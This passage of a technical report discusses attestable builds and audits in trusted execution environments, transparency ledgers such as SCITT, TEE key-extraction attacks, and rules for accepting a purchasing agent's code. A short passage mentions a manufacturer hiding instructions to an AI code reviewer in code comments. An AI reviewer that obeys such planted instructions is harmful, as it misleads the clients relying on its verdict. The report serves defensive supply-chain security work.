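2. The supervisor opens a sandbox, a closed-off area within the TEE. Software in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash.
3. The supervisor stores this hash and refuses any later change to it. Only then does the build start.
4. When the build ends, the sandbox reports the hash of the finished binary.
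5. The hardware signs the measurement of the public image, the source hash and the binary hash together.
6. The server publishes the signed certificate in a transparency log and shuts down the TEE.

A build script can run any command, so without the sandbox a malicious script could replace the stored source hash with the hash of some harmless code. A script can still report a false hash for the binary, but that is useless because the hash won't match the binary that users receive.

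The researchers tested a prototype on 11 programs. Five were Debian packages that still couldn't be reproduced, including the text editor Neovim. The others were the Linux kernel, the compilers Clang and TinyCC, the cryptographic library libsodium, xz, and the prototype's own verification program. They changed none of the source code, and found that a project typically has to change fewer than ten lines of its build settings. The TEE took about 42 seconds to start, which the times below leave out:

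| Set-up | All 11 programs | Clang alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server with a sandbox | 1 h 22 min | 54 min |
| TEE with a standard sandbox | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 63 min |
| TEE with a hardened sandbox | 2 h 14 min (+62%) | 79 min |

The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin found no way to alter the source or binary undetected, provided the TEE is sound and users check the certificate.

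The build doesn't have to be reproducible. If a timestamp changes the image, the certificate contains the hash of the changed image. The manufacturer could therefore skip most of the work of making a build reproducible, which so many of the projects Wilde and colleagues tested failed to do. But the supplier has to trust the hardware maker. In the prototype this was Amazon, whose Nitro system also supplied the isolation.

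A project with a reproducible build can reduce this dependence by compiling the program in TEEs from several chip makers. If all the TEEs certify the same binary, users are safe as long as at least one of the chip makers is sound, even if they don't know which.

The prototype was designed for source code that isn't secret, although the researchers say the method can be adapted. *Kettle*, from the company Confidential.ai, includes an option for secret source code. Its build machine has a reproducible image, so the manufacturer would know the right measurement in advance. The manufacturer could then check the machine before sending the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The cloud provider would never see the code unencrypted.

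### Adding an audit to the chain

A build certificate connects the running image to source code that the supplier can't read. In October 2026, Imamura proposed a second program, the attestable auditor, which runs audit tools on the same source inside a TEE. Let *S* be the source code, *C* the build configuration, *a* the audit configuration and *v* the verdict. The two certificates then contain

$$\text{build: } \big(H(S),\; H(C),\; m(B)\big), \qquad \text{audit: } \big(H(S),\; H(C),\; a,\; v\big).$$

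The audit certificate also includes a hash of any private material the tools need, such as a formal proof. In each case, the hardware signs a report containing a hash of the whole list. The supplier can read *a* and *v* but sees only hashes of *S* and *C*.

Suppose that the supplier and the manufacturer agree on taint analysis, which follows a value through a program to see where it can end up. Their rule is that no supplier's price may reach a file or network connection outside the TEE, except in the final quotation. The manufacturer gives its source code to the builder and the auditor, installs the image that the builder returns, and sends both certificates to the supplier. The supplier's server then takes these steps:

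1. It attests the running agent as usual and obtains its measurement, $m_{\text{live}}$.
2. It checks the hardware signature on the build certificate, and confirms that the measurement in the signed report belongs to the public builder program.
3. It does the same for the audit certificate and the public auditor program.
4. It confirms that *a* contains the agreed rule and that *v* reports no leaks.
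5. It checks that *H(S)* and *H(C)* are the same in both certificates and that $m(B) = m_{\text{live}}$.

If everything agrees, the running agent came from source code in which the tool found no leak. Each of the manufacturer's obvious tricks would fail one of the checks:

| What the manufacturer tries | What the server notices |
|---|---|
| It adds the price-copying line after the audit | The two source hashes differ |
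| It switches the diagnostic log off for the audit and on for the build | The two configuration hashes differ |
| It starts a different image | $m_{\text{live}}$ differs from $m(B)$ |
| It alters the auditor so that it never reports a leak | The auditor has the wrong measurement |
| It writes a certificate itself | The hardware signature is missing or invalid |

The certificates need no nonce because they record a finished computation, and the manufacturer can use them for every server and supplier. But they stop working if the chip maker revokes the firmware version that the builder or auditor ran on. The manufacturer then has to repeat the build or audit on updated hardware. If the build isn't reproducible, the new image will have a new measurement, so the manufacturer also has to replace the running agent.

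Some information can still leak. A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the contents. If the build configuration consisted of 20 on-off switches, a competitor could hash all roughly one million combinations and see which one gives *H(C)*. The manufacturer could prevent this by adding a long random number to the file. A detailed verdict with file names and line numbers would also reveal something about the code, so the two companies should agree beforehand on how much detail *v* will contain.

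### How much of this exists?

Imamura has implemented only the generation of audit certificates. Inside an Intel SGX enclave, the program checks a Python script's syntax and scans it with Bandit, an open-source security analyser. The hardware then signs a report that commits to the script's hash and the results. The demonstration doesn't include a builder or the client's checks of the whole chain, and a single script is far simpler than an inference server. The design also allows AI code review, but that would need a TEE with a suitable GPU.

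Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller prototype for auditing models in *Attestable Audits*. It uses a TEE to run a secret benchmark on a model with secret weights, so users can confirm that the model answering them is the one that got a certain score. They tested it with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model. Amazon's TEEs had no GPU, so the prototype produced about two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They expect a version with GPU support to cost far less. A good score on such a benchmark wouldn't show whether the serving code copies prices to a file.

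### Who checks the builder and the auditor?

If the manufacturer wrote the auditor program and kept it secret, the supplier would have the same problem as before. Imamura therefore requires the builder and auditor programs to be open source with reproducible builds, or at least to have public binaries. Outsiders have to rebuild and review these two programs instead of the agent.

This is still progress, because thousands of operators could use the same builder and auditor. A university group without time to examine every company's agent could examine one builder thoroughly. But neither program is small. The *Attestable builds* prototype has fewer than 5,000 lines of its own code, but its image is almost 1.5 gigabytes because it includes the compilers and an operating system. If one of those compilers had a backdoor of the kind Thompson described, the agent would be compromised even though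 the certificate was genuine.

The auditor also has to protect itself from the code it examines, because some tools run that code. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Malicious code might change the verdict while it runs, so an auditor that runs code needs a sandbox, just as the builder does.

Libraries are another possible gap, because an audit of the manufacturer's own source may not cover the packages it depends on. If the audit covers them, the builder has to use the exact versions that were audited, which pinning can ensure. A library that the agent loads from its surroundings after launch may change without changing *m(B)*, so the supplier's server has to verify it separately.

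### Choosing the audit that passes

Imamura acknowledges that a developer can disclose only the favourable verdicts, as an operator can with human audits. In response, Imamura says clients should specify the audit they require instead of accepting whatever they are given.

That works for a tool that always gives the same result, but results from AI reviewers and fuzzers can vary between runs. If an AI reviewer flags the price-copying line in 80% of independent runs, a manufacturer who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean verdict.

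The auditor program could make this harder by publicly logging each run under the manufacturer's name before releasing the verdict. The supplier would then see that there were nine other runs and could ask for their results.

A log can't record what the manufacturer does on its own computers, where it can rewrite the leak until the required tools no longer detect it. Schnabl and colleagues avoid a similar problem by hiding the benchmark from the model's developer. The supplier could likewise have an outside expert write secret rules and put only the rules' hash in the certificate. The supplier would then have to trust the expert, since it couldn't tell from the hash whether the rules were any good.

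### What is a clean verdict worth?

The hardware proves that a certain tool produced a certain result. How much this tells the supplier depends on the tool:

| Audit | What a clean verdict means for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Bandit | The code contains none of the risky patterns that the tool looks for |
| Fuzzing | The program didn't fail on the inputs tried |
| Taint analysis | The tool found no path from the prices to a forbidden output |
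| AI code review | The model reported no problem when given this prompt |
| Formal proof | The code meets the written specification, if the stated assumptions hold |

Bandit looks for things like passwords written into the code, so an ordinary line that appends a price to a file would probably pass. A formal proof could rule out such a line, but someone would have to write a precise specification and prove that the whole agent meets it, which would be a lot of work for a program of this size.

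Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a manufacturer that hides instructions to an AI reviewer in code comments. A human reader might later notice them in public code, but if the code is closed, the AI reviewer may be the only outsider that ever reads them.

A human auditor can partly make up for this. *Attestable builds* suggests that auditors sign log entries to vouch for a specific version of the source. If an auditor read the purchasing agent's code under a confidentiality agreement and signed *H(S)*, the build certificate would connect that signature to *m(B)*, even without a reproducible build. The WhatsApp audits lacked such a connection. The supplier would have to trust the auditor's judgement, but it would know that the audited code is the code handling its prices.

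### Stolen keys and the choice of host

Both certificates depend on keys inside the processor, which the TEE.fail attack can extract. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) used cheap second-hand parts to record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack works because current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so patterns in the traffic can reveal a secret key.

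The researchers extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign reports for programs that weren't running in a TEE. They also ran GPU programs without protection and passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting evidence from another computer. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered a signing key from software running inside a confidential virtual machine.

A manufacturer that hosted the builder and auditor itself could use a stolen key to forge both certificates. It could certify that its leaky image was built from harmless source code and that the audit had found nothing, and every check by the supplier's server would succeed.

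In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that physical attacks of this kind are outside what its products are meant to prevent. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Attacks don't always require physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from first-generation AMD SEV-SNP processors.

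*Attestable builds* recommends revoking every certificate from a broken type of machine and repeating the builds on newer hardware. This helps once people know about a weakness, but a manufacturer that had stolen a key from its own server would be unlikely to report it.

Imamura proposes that a neutral party host the builder and auditor. The host shouldn't gain from forging certificates, which rules out the manufacturer. It also shouldn't gain from reading the secret source, which rules out the supplier and the manufacturer's competitors. Imamura considers large cloud providers natural candidates because they guard their data centres closely and often keep the locations secret.

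The supplier then needs evidence that the machine belongs to the cloud provider, which ordinary attestation doesn't give. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) suggests that the provider sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The supplier's server would compare this identifier with the one in the chip maker's evidence. If the manufacturer stole a key from its own machine and used it to forge reports, they would identify a processor that the provider had never certified. In tests on Intel hardware, the comparison added about five milliseconds. Sakurai and Imamura both work for Acompany, and their proposals complement each other well.

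There are other ways to establish who controls a machine:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud provider keys | AMD and a registered cloud provider | Only for AMD processors, and apparently only for cloud providers |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Designed only for Intel's TEEs |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations with a joint register | New entries need costly checks and a majority vote |
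| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | The client has to trust that organisation's physical security |

None of these methods helps if the host is dishonest or lets an attacker into its data centre. The supplier could reduce the risk by requiring audit certificates from two hosts that use different makes of processor. This works even if the build isn't reproducible, because both auditors start from the same source and should obtain the same *H(S)*. But the supplier's code could then leak from either host, and Schnabl and colleagues warn that a single broken TEE is enough to expose it.

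A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the hardware by letting the manufacturer prove mathematically that its secret source had passed an audit and produced the running image. Imamura considers current systems impractical for whole builds, fuzzing or AI code review because the work of proving grows with the computation being proved. Research on compilation has barely begun, and *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) is the first study of the idea, as far as its researchers know.

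## Which vouchers should a client require, and what if a patch is urgent?

The supplier has to decide who must vouch for the purchasing agent's code and when. Its server could refuse every new hash until rebuilders and auditors have signed it. Or it could accept a hash as soon as the manufacturer has signed and logged it, and rely on outsiders to expose a bad one later.

### Accept first, audit later

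*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and five colleagues at Microsoft, argues that waiting for every reviewer is unrealistic. Researchers still find critical flaws in code that has been in use for many years, so even a finished review doesn't settle whether code is safe. Cloud services also change often, commonly every week and sometimes urgently to fix a security flaw. If every customer had to finish a review first, the fix would be delayed.

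They propose a Code Transparency Service, which keeps a public ledger of signed claims about code. An update to the purchasing agent would go through it like this:

1. The manufacturer signs a claim that endorses the hash of the new image.
2. The service checks the claim against its registration policy, adds it to the ledger and returns a receipt.
3. The manufacturer gives the image, claim and receipt to its cloud host, which starts the image in a TEE.
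4. The supplier's server checks the attestation report, the claim and the receipt, then sends the prices.

The receipt contains an inclusion proof and the signed root of the ledger's Merkle tree, so the supplier's server can check it without contacting the service. A newer receipt can also prove that no later claim had replaced this one when the service issued the receipt. If the host fetches a new receipt every day, clients can tell they are at most a day behind the latest version.

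This service rejects claims that break its policy, whereas an ordinary log accepts any signed hash. The policy might require that an authorised manager signed the release, that a particular tool scanned the code, or that someone outside the manufacturer's control holds a copy of the build files. The outside copy matters most for closed code, because a later auditor needs files to examine.

The manufacturer can also register a policy in advance that names a build environment and lets a trusted execution environment (TEE) compile future updates in it. When a patch comes out, the host starts the TEE, which builds the image, signs a claim and registers it. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues tested this on several open-source projects, including the inference server Triton, changing only a few lines of the build files. Their prototype registered 1,550 claims per second, so logging should not delay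 a patch, though reading the code might.

### The SCITT standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force is standardising this approach as SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. It published the architecture as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, and Delignat-Lavaud and Fournet are two of the five authors.

Anyone can issue a SCITT statement, including a rebuilder or an auditor, so the supplier could find all the signatures it wants in one log and one format. Issuers may register conflicting statements about the same software, and each client decides whom to believe. The log's operator has to register its own policy, so auditors can check whether the operator followed it.

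According to the IETF document, as with any log, registering a statement doesn't make it true, and issuers can register some statements and withhold others. The standard doesn't cover liability for false statements.

Parts of the standard were still unfinished in the summer of 2026. A receipt format based on Microsoft's CCF was awaiting approval in July, according to the working group's list of documents, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* (IETF). *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) defines the interface for programs that use such a log, and was in the publication queue in mid-August. Individuals have also proposed several SCITT formats for AI agents. Judging by their titles, most would record what an agent did or was allowed to do, not which code it was running.

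### Leaked prices stay leaked

Suppose the manufacturer runs its price-copying image for one afternoon, and an auditor finds the image a month later. The ledger proves who signed it, but the purchasing staff have had the discount schedule for a month and the supplier can't take it back. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues accept that later audits can detect and deter such attacks but not prevent them.

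Deterrence works if cheating doesn't pay. Let *g* be what the manufacturer gains from the schedule, *d* the chance that somebody discovers and proves the theft, and *f* the penalty. A manufacturer that cares only about money will stay honest if

$$d \cdot f > g.$$

If the schedule is worth \$200,000 and the chance of discovery is 30%, the penalty has to exceed about \$670,000. If the ledger holds only the hash of a secret program, the chance of discovery may be so close to zero that no realistic penalty is enough. The threat also would not deter an intruder who has stolen the manufacturer's signing key, since the manufacturer would suffer the penalty.

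The supplier can therefore set stricter requirements for more sensitive data. It might send a single quotation to any logged image, because one leaked price does limited damage, but require signatures from outsiders before it sends the whole schedule. The Microsoft design allows this, since customers can still insist on an audit before they use an update.

### Three kinds of reviewer

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* sorts reviewers, which it calls certifiers, by how they get access to the code. First-party certifiers work for the company that wrote it. Third-party certifiers, such as paid auditors, regulators and large customers, receive special access. Community certifiers read published source code. The framework builds three levels of transparency from these groups:

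| Level | Certifiers added | What the operator has to provide | When they sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First-party | A signed, logged endorsement of each binary | Before release |
| 2 | Third-party | Access to the source, build instructions and a reproducible build | Before or after release |
| 3 | Community | Public source code | Before or after release |

Level 3 only "ideally" includes third-party certifiers, so a service could reach the top level without a professional audit. At level 2, the client has to read the certificate, not just confirm that it exists, because it may describe serious flaws.

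The levels don't quite fit the supplier's needs. They have no separate role for a rebuilder that compiles code without reading it, since a certifier is expected to read the code and either compile it or leave that to a trusted build service. A supplier that asked only for "level 2" would also fail to specify how many outsiders must agree and how old their reviews may be.

### What non-experts prefer

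The same researchers tested whether the levels make people more willing to share data. They recruited 817 people online between August and November 2024 and analysed the answers of 758. Each participant saw six invented virtual assistants that each requested a different kind of personal data. The description stated who had reviewed the system: the company's own experts, outside experts with special access, experts from the wider software community, or nobody. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how comfortable they would feel using each assistant.

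About half the participants watched a short introduction that compared the technology to a safe. The others watched one about a minute longer that explained how the protection can fail and what reviewers do. Both groups were least comfortable with no review. After the short introduction, people were most comfortable with third-party reviewers and rated the company's own staff and the community about equally. After the longer one, comfort rose from no review to review by company staff, then third parties, then the community, and three quarters of participants preferred community review to third-party review.

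Financial data was an exception. There, people preferred community reviewers after the short introduction and third-party reviewers after the longer one.

Two misconceptions help explain the results. In the group with the short introduction, 18% wrongly thought reviewers could see or alter users' data, compared with 6% in the second group. This misconception makes publishing the code sound dangerous. Some people in the first group also thought third-party reviewers were the only real experts or had better access. That belief accounted for 11% of the usable written answers and disappeared in the second group. But the researchers changed the video, the description of third-party reviewers and the comprehension questions at once, so it isn't clear which change helped.

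An operator should therefore tell customers plainly that reviewers see code, not data. The supplier can't learn from the study which reviewers would find a line of code that copies prices, because participants had to assume that all the reviewers were experts, and they rated their own comfort, not the quality of any review.

### An acceptance rule for the purchasing agent

Suppose the supplier names three rebuilders and two auditors. Its server has checked the signature, nonce and key in an attestation report and now has a measurement *h*. As before, *q* is the hash of the file that lists the source, dependencies and build recipe. The server then follows these steps:

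1. Find the manufacturer's signed claim that *q* produces *h*, and check its receipt from the log. If either is missing or invalid, refuse.
2. If the claim has expired, or the manufacturer or a named auditor has revoked it, refuse.
3. Count the named rebuilders who have signed the pair (*q*, *h*). If there are fewer than two, wait.
4. Check that a named auditor has approved the commit in *q*, or has approved an ancestor of it within the past 90 days and every change since. If not, wait.
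5. If a named rebuilder or auditor has an unresolved objection to *q* or *h* in the log, wait and alert a person.
6. Otherwise, accept *h* until the claim expires, which may be at most 30 days after the manufacturer signed it.

An ancestor is an earlier version of the source that the current version descends from. Step 4 lets auditors read only the changes instead of starting again with every release. The words "every change since" are essential because without them the manufacturer could wait for a clean audit and add the price-copying line the next day. New versions of libraries also count as changes.

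For step 5, the server can't rely on documents the manufacturer sends, since a dishonest manufacturer would leave out the objections. An inclusion proof shows that an entry exists, but not that there are no others. The server has to search the log itself, ask a monitor it trusts, or use a log that can also prove an entry is absent. SCITT permits proofs of absence but doesn't require them.

WhatsApp already uses a simpler rule for Private Processing. According to Meta's *Private Processing technical whitepaper*, an image or other file is valid if it belongs to the right section of the log, hasn't expired, has a valid signature from the log, and comes with a valid revocation list that doesn't include it. These conditions roughly match steps 1 and 2. None requires a signature from a rebuilder or auditor, so they protect users against secret releases but would accept a logged image that no outsider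 had examined.

### Three releases

The rule gives a different result for each of the following releases:

| Condition | Routine release, after two days | Security fix, after three hours | Release with a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged and current | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuilders who got *h* | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Audit covers all changes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unresolved objection | No | No | Yes |
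| Result | Accept | Wait | Wait and alert a person |

For the routine release, the manufacturer logs its claim on Monday and the rebuilders finish overnight. An auditor who read the whole program six weeks ago now reads the 400 changed lines, which takes two hours at 200 lines an hour. The server accepts the release on Wednesday. The manufacturer keeps the previous release running for this supplier until then, so the delay does almost no harm.

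A plain two-of-three rule would have accepted the hash despite the disagreement. Under step 5, the server keeps using the previous release while somebody finds out why the third rebuilder got a different result. If that rebuilder used the wrong compiler version, it can repeat the build and register a statement that replaces its objection. If the other two downloaded the same altered library, the pause has protected the prices. If someone at the supplier overrules the objection, that person should sign the decision and log the reason, so that other suppliers can challenge it.

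### When a fix can't wait

The security fix is harder, because the supplier can't safely fall back on the previous release. Suppose a researcher finds that a specially written quotation lets a rival read other suppliers' prices from the agent's memory. The manufacturer has a fix ready within three hours, but no outsider has examined the new code.

The manufacturer should install the fix at once, regardless of its clients' rules, to protect the prices the agent already holds. The supplier only has to decide whether to send more prices.

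Its server first has to receive notice that the old hash is bad. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, but each list's signature lasts for 24 hours, so a malicious host could keep presenting an old list and a client might accept a revoked image for up to a day. Hess and colleagues, who reviewed the service, suggested building a minimum version number into the phone app and, in the long term, letting log proofs expire after 24 hours.

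If the latest release introduced the flaw, the operator may be able to roll back to the previous release, which already has all its signatures. A minimum version number or an expired claim can prevent this. If older releases have the same flaw, the operator has three options.

If a patch is urgent, the supplier's server can accept it temporarily with only the manufacturer's signature and a log entry, on condition that outsiders sign soon. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* suggests that the operator's endorsement include a promise of an outside audit by a stated date. The server can read that date automatically and reject the hash if no certificate has appeared by then.

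An operator could fake an emergency. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe one that passes off spying code as a security update, perhaps under pressure from a local authority. A short deadline limits the damage if the supplier sends new secrets every day, but the manufacturer needs only a minute to copy a discount schedule. During an exception, the server should therefore send only the price needed for the current order. The supplier could also allow no more than one exception every three months, so that the manufacturer can't declare emergencies routinely.

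The supplier can instead require an on-call reviewer to sign the fix before its server accepts it, much as Trail of Bits advised Meta to do for fixes to flaws that are still secret. Meta says it may learn of flaws in other companies' software under a confidentiality agreement, and that it then typically releases the fixed image to researchers within 90 days. A reviewer under the same agreement could examine the fix on the first day.

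Even if a fix is only 40 lines long, the reviewer has to compare the complete old and new sources, including dependencies, to check that nothing else changed. The reviewer also needs to know that the image came from the new source. If the rebuilders can't finish in time, a TEE can compile the fix under a policy registered beforehand and certify the result. The supplier would then depend on one person's judgement and one chip maker for a day or two, until the usual signatures arrive.

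The third option is to send nothing until the fix satisfies the full rule. This is safest for the schedule, but orders have to wait. It also lets anyone who can slow down the rebuilders or auditors keep the service closed.

A rough calculation shows how the supplier might choose. Suppose a leak of the schedule would cost it \$200,000 and a day without orders \$1,000. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the fix contains a leak, sending the schedule without a review has an expected cost of \$2,000, so it should wait. A reviewer who finds 80% of such leaks reduces the chance after a clean review to about 0.2% and the expected cost to \$400. Paying for the review is then worthwhile if the supplier's share of the fee is less than \$600. Without a reviewer, the supplier should make an exception only if it puts the chance of a leak below

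$$\frac{1{,}000}{200{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

Sometimes the manufacturer doesn't control the timing either. *Transparency has value* describes how BlackLotus, a threat to the firmware that starts computers, forced cloud providers to restart customers' virtual machines with new firmware in 2023. The providers did this faster than most customers could have. But new firmware can change the measurement, and a client with its own list of hashes would then see one it didn't recognize. *Transparency has value* argues that cloud providers should announce new firmware, with its source and measurement, well before installing it. That would help with routine updates, but in an emergency there may be no time for an announcement.

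### Who pays for people to stand by?

A reviewer that can answer within hours costs money even when there is nothing to review. So far, operators have usually paid for reviews one at a time, as Meta did for WhatsApp. An operator could instead put a reviewer on a yearly contract, but the reviewer would then depend for income on the company whose emergency releases it has to question.

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a limited number of organisations to carry out audits, because audits are expensive, and point out that everyone who uses the shared ledger benefits from them. This gives each customer a reason to let somebody else pay. The manufacturer's suppliers could solve this by sharing the cost. If 40 suppliers split a \$60,000 yearly contract, each would pay \$1,500, and they could choose the reviewer together.

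Clients might also buy the whole check as a service. *Transparency has value* reports that Mike Bursell, a leader of the Confidential Computing Consortium, considers verifying attestations for customers a viable business. Such a company could employ rebuilders and reviewers and spread their cost over many clients. The supplier would still need to see the signed statements behind each answer. Otherwise it would be trusting the verification company's word instead of the manufacturer's.
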